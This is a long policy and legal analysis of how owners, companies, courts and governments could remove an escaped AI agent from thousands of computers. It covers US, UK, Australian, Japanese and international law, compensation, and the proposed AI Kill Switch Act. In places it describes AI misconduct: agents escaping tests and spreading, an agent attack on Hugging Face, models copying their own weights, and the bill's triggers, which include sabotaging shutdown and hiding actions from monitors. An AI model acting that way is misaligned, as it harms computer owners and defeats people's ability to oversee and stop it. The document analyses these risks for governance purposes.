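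Many owners would be better off without the agent, but responders may still owe them something for harm done in removing it. *Compensating beneficiaries* argues that a person may be owed compensation even for a justified act that benefits them. Eggert (2018) argues, in the context of armed intervention, that standing to benefit does not make it permissible to expose people to greater risk. If a laptop just runs faster after the removal, an explanation should be enough. If the removal saved the laptop from theft but destroyed a week's accounts, the owner still has a reasonable complaint about that loss.

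### Could a tiny chance of catastrophe justify anything?

Awkwardly, the break-even formula can justify removal however small the chance of harm, as long as the harm is large enough. Suppose the agent might cause a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. Removal that halves the risk would break even at a chance of one in ten million. Nobody can tell a one in ten million chance from a one in a billion chance during an emergency. It seems that anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could justify deleting files on every computer in the country, or worse. Philosophers call arguments of this form Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who gets a wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

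One reply is to demand evidence of how likely the disaster is. Himma considered a trace that passes through North Korean government computers and conceivably brings two nuclear powers to the brink of war, which would be far worse than letting a hacker go free. Himma did not think this settled the matter, because a company would have little reliable evidence about how likely it was. The same standard should apply to imagined disasters used to justify intervention. Remote dangers usually exist on both sides, since a mass deletion might also provoke the agent, cripple hospitals or start a conflict with another state, and without evidence nobody can say which are more likely.

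This reply works only against made-up probabilities. If tests suggested a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $100 trillion catastrophe, halving that chance would be worth $50 billion, and ignoring it because it was small would be reckless. New dangers also tend to leave little evidence before they happen. Responders should therefore ask how well the evidence supports an estimate, instead of dismissing every probability below a fixed threshold.

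Responders can also begin with reversible steps, which need less evidence. An internet provider might reasonably restrict a television box on a suspicion that would not justify wiping it. If the first step works, the case for the next one is weaker. Suppose quarantine reduces the chance of the $1 billion harm from 2% to 0.2%. Deletion would then prevent an expected harm of only $1 million and cost the owners $5 million, so the original 2% risk would no longer justify it. But quarantine can also do permanent harm, for instance to a patient who depends on the connection, so responders have to check for such cases even when they plan only to quarantine.

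The remaining reply is that there are limits to what anyone may impose on an innocent person, however the total harms and benefits compare. The owner's right is a reason against harming that person, and imagining a worse disaster doesn't weaken it. Responders might decide in advance not to wipe machines they have no specific reason to suspect, or to take any step likely to kill someone. The usual objection is that an absolute limit would be monstrous if breaking it were the only way to save millions of lives. Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, so they already think such limits can be overridden.

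Responders could exceed the limits only if they had evidence about the agent in question. If investigators found that it had entered the control systems of several power stations and was testing how to shut them down, responders could justify measures that the limits would otherwise forbid. The possibility of a capable agent doing this one day would not be enough.

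## What the law allows on another person's computer

Deleting an agent from a stranger's computer may be a crime even when it is morally justified. Computer-crime laws generally prohibit accessing a computer without permission, whatever the reason, and the main exceptions are for officials with legal authority.

### Why a well-meant deletion is usually an offence

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits seven categories of conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*. A volunteer who deleted an agent from someone else's computer would risk violating at least two of these prohibitions. One is on entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, which the volunteer would probably do just by looking for the agent's files. The other, in section 1030(a)(5), is on damaging a computer without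 authorisation. Damage includes any impairment of data or a program, and the agent is a program. A defence lawyer could argue that removing an intruder repairs a computer, but the volunteer would still have entered it without permission. The maximum sentence for intentional damage is ten years if it affects ten or more computers within a year, so cleaning ten of the 10,000 hosts would be enough.

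In Britain, section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to seek access to programs or data on a computer when you know you have no authority. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 3 sets a maximum of ten years for a knowingly unauthorised act intended to impair the operation of a program, even temporarily, and a person who deletes an agent intends to impair its operation. If that person recklessly caused serious disruption to a health service by removing the agent, the maximum would be 14 years, and it could be life if people died or were injured.

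The British offences depend on what the person knows. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance says that recklessness about permission is not enough for the section 1 offence. A responder who honestly but wrongly believed that the owner had agreed should therefore be safe from conviction, but one who only expected the owner to agree if asked probably would not be.

The law has no exemption for developers dealing with agents they built, so a company would need permission to delete a program that its agent had left on a stranger's server. An internet provider is in a better legal position when it quarantines a customer, because it acts on its own network and usually under a contract that allows disconnection.

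A volunteer could try to plead necessity. English courts accept a defence of acting under the pressure of circumstances, but it normally requires a threat of death or serious injury. In 2001, the US Supreme Court questioned whether federal judges may recognise a necessity defence that Congress has not written into the law. Such a defence might succeed for someone who removed an agent that was tampering with a ventilator, but probably not for someone protecting a bank's money.

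Prosecutors may also decide not to bring charges. Under the British guidance, they should consider the harm to victims and whether the suspect wanted money, and both factors would favor a careful volunteer. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who told a senior police officer that they had entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would take the public interest into account. Security companies say they can't get insurance or instruct their staff on the basis of such assurances.

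In May 2026, the British government announced plans to amend the Act, but the changes would not help anyone who removes agents. According to The Record's sources, the new defence would cover only people who scan systems for weaknesses, and they would have to stop as soon as they found one. Only about 300 people hold the accreditation the defence would require.

### Proposals to let victims strike back

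Supporters of private counter-hacking argue that the police do not have enough staff to respond to every attack. US Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017. The bill returned in 2019, but neither version received a floor vote, according to The Cipher Brief. Stener, in *Delegating Hacking Back*, attributes Congress's reluctance to concerns about foreign policy, immunity and identifying the attacker.

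According to Lawfare, the 2019 bill would have let a victim enter other computers to disrupt an attack on its own network or to monitor the attacker. But it would not have protected anyone who destroyed information belonging to somebody else, and owners could still have sued. Even if Congress had passed the bill, a company would have had no clear right to delete an agent from an innocent owner's machine.

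More recent proposals target foreign attackers. In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to revive letters of marque, which once licensed private ships to attack a country's enemies. The bill would let the president issue them to private hackers (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, 2026).

In August, President Trump signed a memorandum that created a more closely supervised programme. The memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), allows vetted American companies to spy on, disrupt or destroy the systems of foreign criminal groups. Officials must approve each operation in writing. A company that finds it has unintentionally targeted a computer in the United States must stop and report the mistake.

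The programme might help against a foreign gang that uses an AI agent. It would do little about an agent that acts for nobody, since the permitted targets are criminal groups, and it wouldn't let companies remove agents from computers in American homes. A company that took part would also run legal risks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement agencies, but Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) finds it unclear whether the exemption covers a private company working for them. American approval gives the company no immunity in the country where the target is.

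### How a Rule 41 warrant works

The FBI has usually relied on search warrants to remove malware from private machines. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure determines which judge can issue them. Judges could once authorise searches only within their own district, with a few exceptions. The Justice Department complained that it was impossible in practice to coordinate simultaneous warrants against a botnet in all 94 districts. Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) has let one judge authorise remote searches across the country.

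Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 hosts are in the United States and the FBI wants to remove the agent from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) sets out the requirements, which would apply as follows:

1. The FBI must be investigating a violation of section 1030(a)(5), the part of the hacking law that deals with damage.
2. The hosts must be "protected computers", which in practice includes almost any computer connected to the internet. Someone must have damaged them without authorisation, and they must be in at least five districts.
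3. The FBI applies to a magistrate judge in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred. It gives its evidence under oath and describes what it wants to search and seize.
4. The judge decides whether there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the things the FBI wants are connected with a crime and are on those computers. If there is, the judge must issue the warrant.
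5. The FBI normally has 14 days to carry out the search. It must do so in the daytime unless it has a good reason to work at night.
6. The FBI must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant and a receipt. It can do this electronically, for example through their internet providers. A court can delay notice, generally for up to 30 days, if telling owners immediately might have harmful results such as the destruction of evidence.

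The rule covers only computers that someone has already damaged. The FBI couldn't use it to repair vulnerable machines the agent hadn't reached, or to release a counter-worm that would enter them.

Probable cause also limits how uncertain the FBI can be about which machines are hosts. The standard has no fixed percentage and does not require the FBI to be more likely right than wrong. A judge would probably reject a list like the one in the earlier example of a broad scan, where only 9% of the flagged machines were hosts. A list that was 92% correct should be good enough. Between those figures, the outcome might depend on the judge.

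The 14 days could be a problem if the agent spreads quickly. If the number of copies doubled every three days, it would grow about 25-fold in that time, and most of the new hosts would not be on the original list. The FBI might avoid repeated applications by describing the hosts in terms of something they all do, such as contacting a particular server. That works less well when the copies behave differently from one another.

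Rule 41 lets investigators "seize or copy" information but does not mention deleting it. Prosecutors have dealt with this by treating removal as seizure. In an operation against Cyclops Blink, a botnet run by Russian military intelligence, they argued that the malware was both evidence of a crime and a tool for committing it, and asked for permission to copy it, remove it and block remote access to the devices. The argument works well for malware, but the rule also covers property "used in committing a crime", whoever owns it, so a warrant might extend to a model that the computer's owner had lawfully installed and the agent was using.

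### Objections to one warrant for thousands of owners

The Constitution requires a warrant to describe specifically the place to be searched. Critics doubt that one warrant can do this for thousands of computers that the judge and the FBI have never seen. The committee that drafted the 2016 amendment left the question to later court cases. Few such cases are likely, because the judge hears only from the government before issuing the warrant, most owners learn of the search afterwards, and an owner who has lost only a malicious file has no reason to sue.

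Orin Kerr, a law professor on the subcommittee that considered the change, suggested a narrower rule. According to the ACLU, his rule would have let judges authorise searches outside their district only when nobody could reasonably establish where the computer was. This would have covered suspects who hide their location, but not most infected home computers, whose internet addresses usually show roughly where they are. Senators Ron Wyden and Rand Paul tried to stop the broader amendment in Congress and failed.

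American law has long allowed searches of people whom nobody suspects. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a search of a student newspaper for photographs of a violent protest. The judge only has to connect the property, not its owner, with a crime. A search of a computer can therefore be lawful even if, as some people object, its owner is a victim of the crime.

A more serious weakness is that Rule 41 does not require the judge to consider whether removal might do more harm than good. If there is probable cause, the judge must issue the warrant, whether the host is a spare laptop or a computer that helps run an intensive care unit. The Constitution does require officers to act reasonably during a search, but an owner can usually object only afterwards. Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026) notes that the FBI promises in its new cyber strategy to collect evidence by the least intrusive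 feasible method. This is useful, but it applies to evidence and doesn't directly address the risk of breaking something during removal.

### When no human committed a crime

The hacking law applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally. It clearly covers a criminal who releases an agent to break into computers. It might not cover a company whose agent breaks out of a badly designed test, because nobody at the company meant the agent to enter anyone else's computer. The agent itself can't be guilty of a crime under current law.

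The FBI could probably still get a warrant in the first days of an outbreak. Rule 41 requires only an investigation of a violation, and investigators could rarely rule out a human culprit so early. But the more evidence they found that the spread was an accident, the weaker their grounds for another warrant would be. An accidental outbreak could be just as dangerous as a deliberate one, so it makes little sense for the power to remove copies to depend on intent.

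Civil court orders have a similar limitation. In 2014 the Justice Department used a law against fraud to get an order against the Gameover Zeus botnet, and in 2020 Microsoft got one against the Trickbot botnet. Such cases can proceed against unidentified defendants, but a person or organisation must still have done something unlawful.

The law on fires is a better model. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant, even if they don't suspect arson. A court might extend this reasoning to a computer on which an agent was endangering lives, but would be less likely to if the agent was only stealing money or spreading quietly. The Court has also approved warrants for building inspectors who have no reason to suspect a crime, as long as the inspections follow reasonable standards. Congress could create a similar warrant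 for dangerous programs and require the judge to consider the risk to the computer's owner.

In its strategy, the FBI promises to "pursue the actor, not the victim". If an agent acts for nobody, the only things left to pursue are its copies on the victims' machines.

### Emergency powers in Australia and Japan

Australia and Japan have powers that depend on the danger and do not require an investigation into a crime.

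| | United States: Rule 41(b)(6)(B) | Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Japan: active cyber defence laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since December 2016 | Intervention power since December 2021 | Power to neutralise servers since 1 October 2026 |
| Main condition | Probable cause, in an investigation of computer damage | A cyber incident that threatens serious national harm | An urgent need to prevent serious harm |
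| Who approves | A magistrate judge | The responsible minister, with the agreement of the prime minister and defence minister | An independent commission |
| Which machines | Damaged computers in at least five districts | Computers that belong to critical infrastructure | Servers used for attacks |

The Australian power is meant as a last resort. The minister must first be satisfied that no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. The minister can then order the owner of the infrastructure to act. The minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to step in only if the owner is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident and an order wouldn't solve the problem. The agency may then enter the affected computers, delete data or programs, and disconnect machines. The intervention must be proportionate and technically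 feasible, and the authorisation lasts at most 20 days. In 2024, Parliament widened the government's power to give orders, but direct intervention still requires a cyber incident.

These conditions are much closer to the moral test of necessity than Rule 41 is, because they require that milder measures be tried first and that the intervention be weighed against the danger. The power could be useful for hosts in a large hospital or at an energy company. It would not cover an infected television box in someone's living room, even if thousands of such boxes were attacking the hospital.

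Japan passed its pre-emptive cybersecurity laws in May 2025. Police and the Self-Defence Forces, Japan's military, can now enter hostile servers to prevent an attack once an independent commission headed by a former senior judge gives final permission, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. If there is no time to ask, the police may act first and inform the commission afterwards. They can delete malicious programs from the servers, as Jiji Press' *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始* reports. The police will handle most attacks, and the military will join them in the most serious cases.

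Only part of the system is working so far. New powers to collect and use communications data take effect on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, the Japanese government must rely more on reports from companies and foreign governments to find hostile servers. Recorded Future expects the main practical difficulty to be connecting such clues quickly enough. It also warns hosting companies that the authorities may act against malicious systems on their infrastructure.

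The Japanese power would suit the few strong servers that direct an agent's weaker copies. Approving thousands of separate removals from household devices would be much slower, unless the commission approved them as a group.

### Entering computers in other countries

A warrant from an American judge does not give the FBI authority in France or Brazil. Under international law, each state is sovereign over its own territory, and foreign police may not exercise their powers there without its consent. States disagree about how strictly this applies to computers. France holds that any unauthorised entry into French systems by another state may violate its sovereignty. Britain has held since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty prohibits a cyber operation that falls short of coercing another state. Quietly deleting an agent from a computer in another country might therefore be unlawful in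 the French view but lawful in the British one.

Good intentions may not make a cleanup lawful, as a dispute about naval mines shows. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible for the deaths because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. But the court found that the British minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty. A government agency that removed an AI agent from computers in another country without permission would be in much the same position as the Royal Navy.

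The simplest solution is to ask each state for consent, because a removal it has agreed to does not violate its sovereignty. Ten countries consented to the French-led removal of PlugX and went through with it. But responders would need a quick answer from every country with affected computers.

A state that refuses to help may be breaking a duty of its own. The *Corfu Channel* judgment established that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. This duty, known as due diligence, requires reasonable efforts, so a poor country that tried and failed to find the hosts on its territory would not have broken it. Some governments doubt that the duty is legally binding in cyberspace. Responders should still send the state clear evidence, because it can't be at fault for ignoring hosts it didn't know about.

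When one state breaks its obligations, the state it has injured may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts allowed in order to press the other state to comply. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must normally demand compliance first, but it can act at once if its rights urgently need protection.

Countermeasures are hard to justify when an agent acts for no state. If Russian military intelligence had released the agent, Russia would be responsible, and other states could direct countermeasures at Russia. But a state is not normally responsible for what a private company or criminal does, and it is not responsible for an agent just because some hosts are on its territory. The injured state would have to show that the host state had broken a duty of its own, most likely due diligence. With hosts in 30 countries, it would need to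 show this for each country, and it could not justify entering computers in a country that was doing its best to help.

### The plea of necessity

A state can also plead necessity, which does not require anyone else to have done wrong. Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, sets out the conditions. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts generally accept this one as a statement of existing law. A state may rely on necessity only if:

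- its act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger;
- the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states it affects, or of the international community as a whole;
- the obligation it is breaking does not itself rule out the plea;
- the state has not contributed to the situation.

The commission gave the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground outside British territorial waters in 1967 and began to leak oil. The danger was obvious and the ship was already wrecked. Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil after milder measures, including attempts to save the ship, had failed, and no state protested.

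Most pleas of necessity are weaker. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that necessity justified abandoning a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. Hungary feared environmental damage, but the court found that the danger was not certain or imminent enough, that Hungary had other ways to respond, and that it had helped cause the situation.

All three problems could arise with an AI agent. Responders may not know how dangerous it is until it has done serious harm. Article 25's condition that the act be the "only way" is also stricter than the moral test, under which responders can weigh how likely each measure is to work. A state normally cannot plead necessity if it has a lawful alternative, even one that is more expensive or less convenient. If the host state could have its own internet providers quarantine the machines, a foreign agency would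 struggle to justify deleting the agent.

The last condition would be awkward for a country whose company had built the agent. The company's mistake isn't automatically the government's, and a minor contribution doesn't defeat a plea of necessity. But other states could argue that weak regulation had contributed substantially to the escape. The United States is home to several leading developers, so it might find it harder to plead necessity than a country with no AI industry.

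Necessity fits best when an agent is about to cause a disaster from a country with no working government to ask. Even then, the articles leave open whether the state that acted must compensate others for the damage.

### Who pays for the damage

Under American common law, whether an owner is paid for damaged property can depend on whom the damage was meant to protect. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew reasonably kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm because it might otherwise have been lost. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the shipping company had to pay because it had deliberately saved its own property at the dock owner's expense, which is called private necessity.

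*Surocco v. Geary* (1853) concerned a fire in San Francisco. The city's chief official, John Geary, had Pascal Surocco's house blown up to stop the fire from spreading. Surocco sued, arguing that he could have saved more of his belongings with more time. The California Supreme Court decided that Geary owed nothing under the doctrine of public necessity, because he had reasonably destroyed the house to protect the city.

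By analogy, a bank that damaged a stranger's laptop to protect its own systems would have to pay for the damage, even if a court excused the intrusion. But the FBI might owe nothing for the same damage if it had acted to protect the public. Letting the FBI owe nothing conflicts with the view that responders owe a moral debt even when they act rightly.

Owners could argue that the Fifth Amendment entitles them to compensation, because the government may not take private property for public use without paying for it. American courts have often rejected this argument when the police damage property. In 2015, police in Colorado largely destroyed Leo Lech's house during a 19-hour standoff with an armed shoplifter who had no connection to him. The city offered him $5,000, and in *Lech v. Jackson* (2019) a federal appeals court held that the destruction was not a taking under the Fifth Amendment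 because the police were enforcing the criminal law.

In 2020, police did about $60,000 of damage to Vicki Baker's house in Texas when they forced their way in to catch a fugitive. A federal appeals court decided in 2023 that the Fifth Amendment did not require payment because the damage had been necessary to prevent imminent harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's case in 2024, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that whether the amendment requires payment in such cases was an important and unsettled question. An owner whose computer the FBI ruined while removing an AI agent would face the same uncertainty.

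An owner might have a stronger case if they could show that officials had been careless. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, though not for many decisions that involve judgement or policy. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court revived a lawsuit by a family whose home the FBI had raided by mistake, and told a lower court to reconsider whether that exception applied. Wiping the wrong computer because of a false alarm would raise similar issues. Most losses would be too small to justify hiring a lawyer, so a simple claims process would help an owner who has lost $500 more than a right to sue would.

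### Recovering the money from the developer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent design of software. A computer owner who accused a developer of carelessness would therefore have to sue under ordinary negligence law and show that the developer's failure to take reasonable care caused the loss.

The developer might be liable even if the responders caused the damage. American courts usually hold that someone who carelessly injures another person is also responsible for harm from the medical treatment that follows, because the need for treatment was foreseeable. Owners could argue that the need to remove an escaped agent was just as foreseeable. Owners would have more trouble recovering lost income, because courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. A shop might be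 paid for a ruined computer but not for the sales it missed while it was offline.

A stricter rule would make the developer pay even if it had been careful. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English court made a mill owner pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, though he had not been negligent himself. A court could treat an escaped agent like the water, but judges have since narrowed the rule.

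European consumers may soon find it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by software. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer certain kinds of harm from a defective product don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The harm can include the destruction of private data, such as family photographs, but not data that someone uses for work. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British government will consult in 2027 on who should be liable when insecure technology leads to a breach.

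These routes all require the owner to know whose agent it was. A company that runs a closed model may have records that connect it to the damage. For a resident copy of an open-weight model, the owner may learn which company trained it but not who turned it into an agent or removed its safety training. The original developer could then argue that it released a safe model and that a stranger made it dangerous. The European directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so for some models there may be no developer to sue.

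## Who should decide

No single person or organisation has the authority, information and technical means to stop the agent on all 10,000 hosts. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) calls whoever can technically carry out a shutdown the "intervention owner", and notes that this may not be the company that developed the AI system. Owners, providers and developers can each stop some of the copies, so somebody has to decide which of them should act.

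### Seven candidates

| Candidate | Speed | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Minutes, once warned | What the machine is for | Harm to strangers costs the owner nothing | Liable for own conduct | Own machines |
| Developer | Minutes to hours | The model | Loses money by stopping it | Courts, customers and regulators | Own servers |
| Cloud or internet provider | Minutes to hours | Traffic and computing load | Loses customers by disconnecting them | Contracts and regulators | Own customers |
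| Court | Hours to days | What the applicant presents | Very little | Appeals and written reasons | Its own jurisdiction |
| Civilian cyber agency | Hours to days | Reports from many victims | May protect its government or industry | Ministers, parliament and courts | Whatever the law allows |
| Military | Hours, if prepared | Foreign networks | May want to keep its methods secret | Little public scrutiny | Foreign machines, at the risk of conflict |
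| International body | Probably weeks | Reports from many countries | Rivalry among members | Member states | Depends on members' consent |

Owners of infected computers and developers of the agents both have reasons to delay a response. A firm may keep an infected server running through its busiest week because the agent is attacking somebody else. A developer that admits its agent has escaped risks lawsuits and may have to stop selling the model. But the firm knows what would break if the server stopped, and the developer knows how the model behaves, so whoever decides needs to hear from both.

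When a machine's owner can't be reached, the provider can usually act fastest because its contract already allows it to disconnect the machine. But providers can't see what a machine is for, and they have little to gain from disconnecting paying customers to protect strangers.

Judges are the most independent, but may hear only one side. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how American officials could stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and lawfully, and that if private firms refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. It also criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. In two recent events, for instance, backup power kept data centres running after they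 lost their grid connection.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the American civilian cyber agency, but its capacity is in doubt. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer urged Congress in November 2026 to make sure CISA has enough staff, technology and money.

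Military cyber units have experience breaking into foreign systems. But a government that finds a foreign military unit in its hospitals' computers may not believe that the unit was there only to delete an AI agent. Rival countries might more readily accept an international body, but no such body can currently order an internet provider to disconnect a customer.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

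The US government has already had AI models shut down in an emergency, apparently under a law meant to control exports. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic told users it could not reliably check their nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It therefore withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later.

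In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely relied on export controls, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter, immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

Rozenshtein finds this legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, which someone could send abroad. But people who use a hosted model never receive the weights. The law may also cover dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, but that would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to block those answers. It is also unclear whether using an American model from abroad counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend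 export law to remote access, which export controls had not traditionally covered.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared.

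Outsiders could not judge who was right. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, but it also competes with Anthropic. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the shutdown, without independent validation or a public written record. The Pentagon was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time. Rasser argues that even a sound technical case needs a proper process, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a grudge motivated it.

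The episode is an imperfect guide to an outbreak, because no agent had escaped and the government was worried about what people might do with the models. But it does show that officials can get a hosted model switched off within hours. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available. The Washington think tank CEPA said the shutdown also hurt people who defend computer systems. In an outbreak, responders might likewise depend on the model that officials wanted to stop.

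In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The June order illustrates all three problems. The commerce secretary made the decision under a trade law. The order formally applied to foreigners but in practice cut off everyone. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger, so the company had no stated standard to try to meet.

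### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January. If that doesn't happen, its supporters would have to reintroduce it, but conditions would be better. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won large majorities in both chambers.

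The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

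Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The bill defines a covered incident as one of the following, outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
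- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

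The secretary of homeland security could order the company to act in proportion to the danger after determining that such an incident had occurred. The secretary would have to work through the director of CISA and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider graduated measures. A company might first slow the model or disable one capability, then move customers to an earlier version before shutting anything down. Anadolu points out that the company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives the department no direct access to the company's servers.

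After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check this and report to Congress. A fingerprint of the preserved weights could help responders recognise unaltered copies on other machines.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

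Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that earned $500 million a year from the model, each day's $20 million fine would equal about 15 days' revenue. For a company that earned $20 billion, it would equal about a third of a day's revenue, which might not be enough to make the company shut down its main product.

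The triggers are so broad that they would cover a model that hid a trivial action from its monitor, so much would depend on the secretary's judgment of which incidents were serious enough to justify an order. Yet the secretary could issue an order only after an incident, even if investigators had good evidence that one was about to happen. The 15-day reporting period is also far too long for a spreading agent. If the number of copies doubled every three days, there would be 32 times as many by the time the report was due.

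### Which copies the bill would reach

An order binds only "the covered entity at issue". It would work well if the 10,000 machines held footholds and the model ran on a large American company's servers. According to his office (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu said Congress should act because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies, and the bill suits that situation.

An order to cut off an agent's access to a model would work less well if the agent can change models. In USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the model to an actor whom an understudy can replace. An agent that lost access to OpenAI's models could switch to Anthropic's, then to those of other American companies, and finally to a Chinese model. The department would need a separate order for each American provider and would have no authority over the Chinese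 one. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work, but even that would leave resident copies running. The American providers could at least agree in advance that they would all refuse requests from the same agent.

The bill would not stop a copy already running on someone else's computer. If a closed model obtained its own weights without permission and copied them to a stranger's server, that would clearly count as a covered incident. The secretary could then order the developer to stop the versions on its own servers, but the bill does not authorise anyone to enter the stranger's server, nor does it order that server's owner to act.

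The small open-weight models that fit on household devices almost certainly cost far less than $100 million to develop, so they would not be covered. The publisher of a very large one might be covered if it also sold access to the model, but it could shut down only its own service, not the copies that other people had downloaded. The duty to maintain the ability to "shut down such technology" might apply only to that service. On a stricter reading, a covered company could never release the weights, because it could not shut down the downloaded copies. The bill leaves this question to the department, which must consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions.

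Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which such an order could fail even for a closed model on a known machine. A medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and sends the firm falsified records. The bill might cover the developer, but the developer has no control over the adapted agent. The firm could act, but it would probably earn too little from the agent for the bill to cover it.

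### The dispute over the bill

The bill's sponsors mainly argue that no law requires a developer to be able to stop its own model. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June because it had nothing better. It also cites a poll in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Mark Beall, a supporter from the advocacy group AI Policy Network, argues that just as brakes allow people to drive fast, reliable controls will let companies release products faster and win customers.

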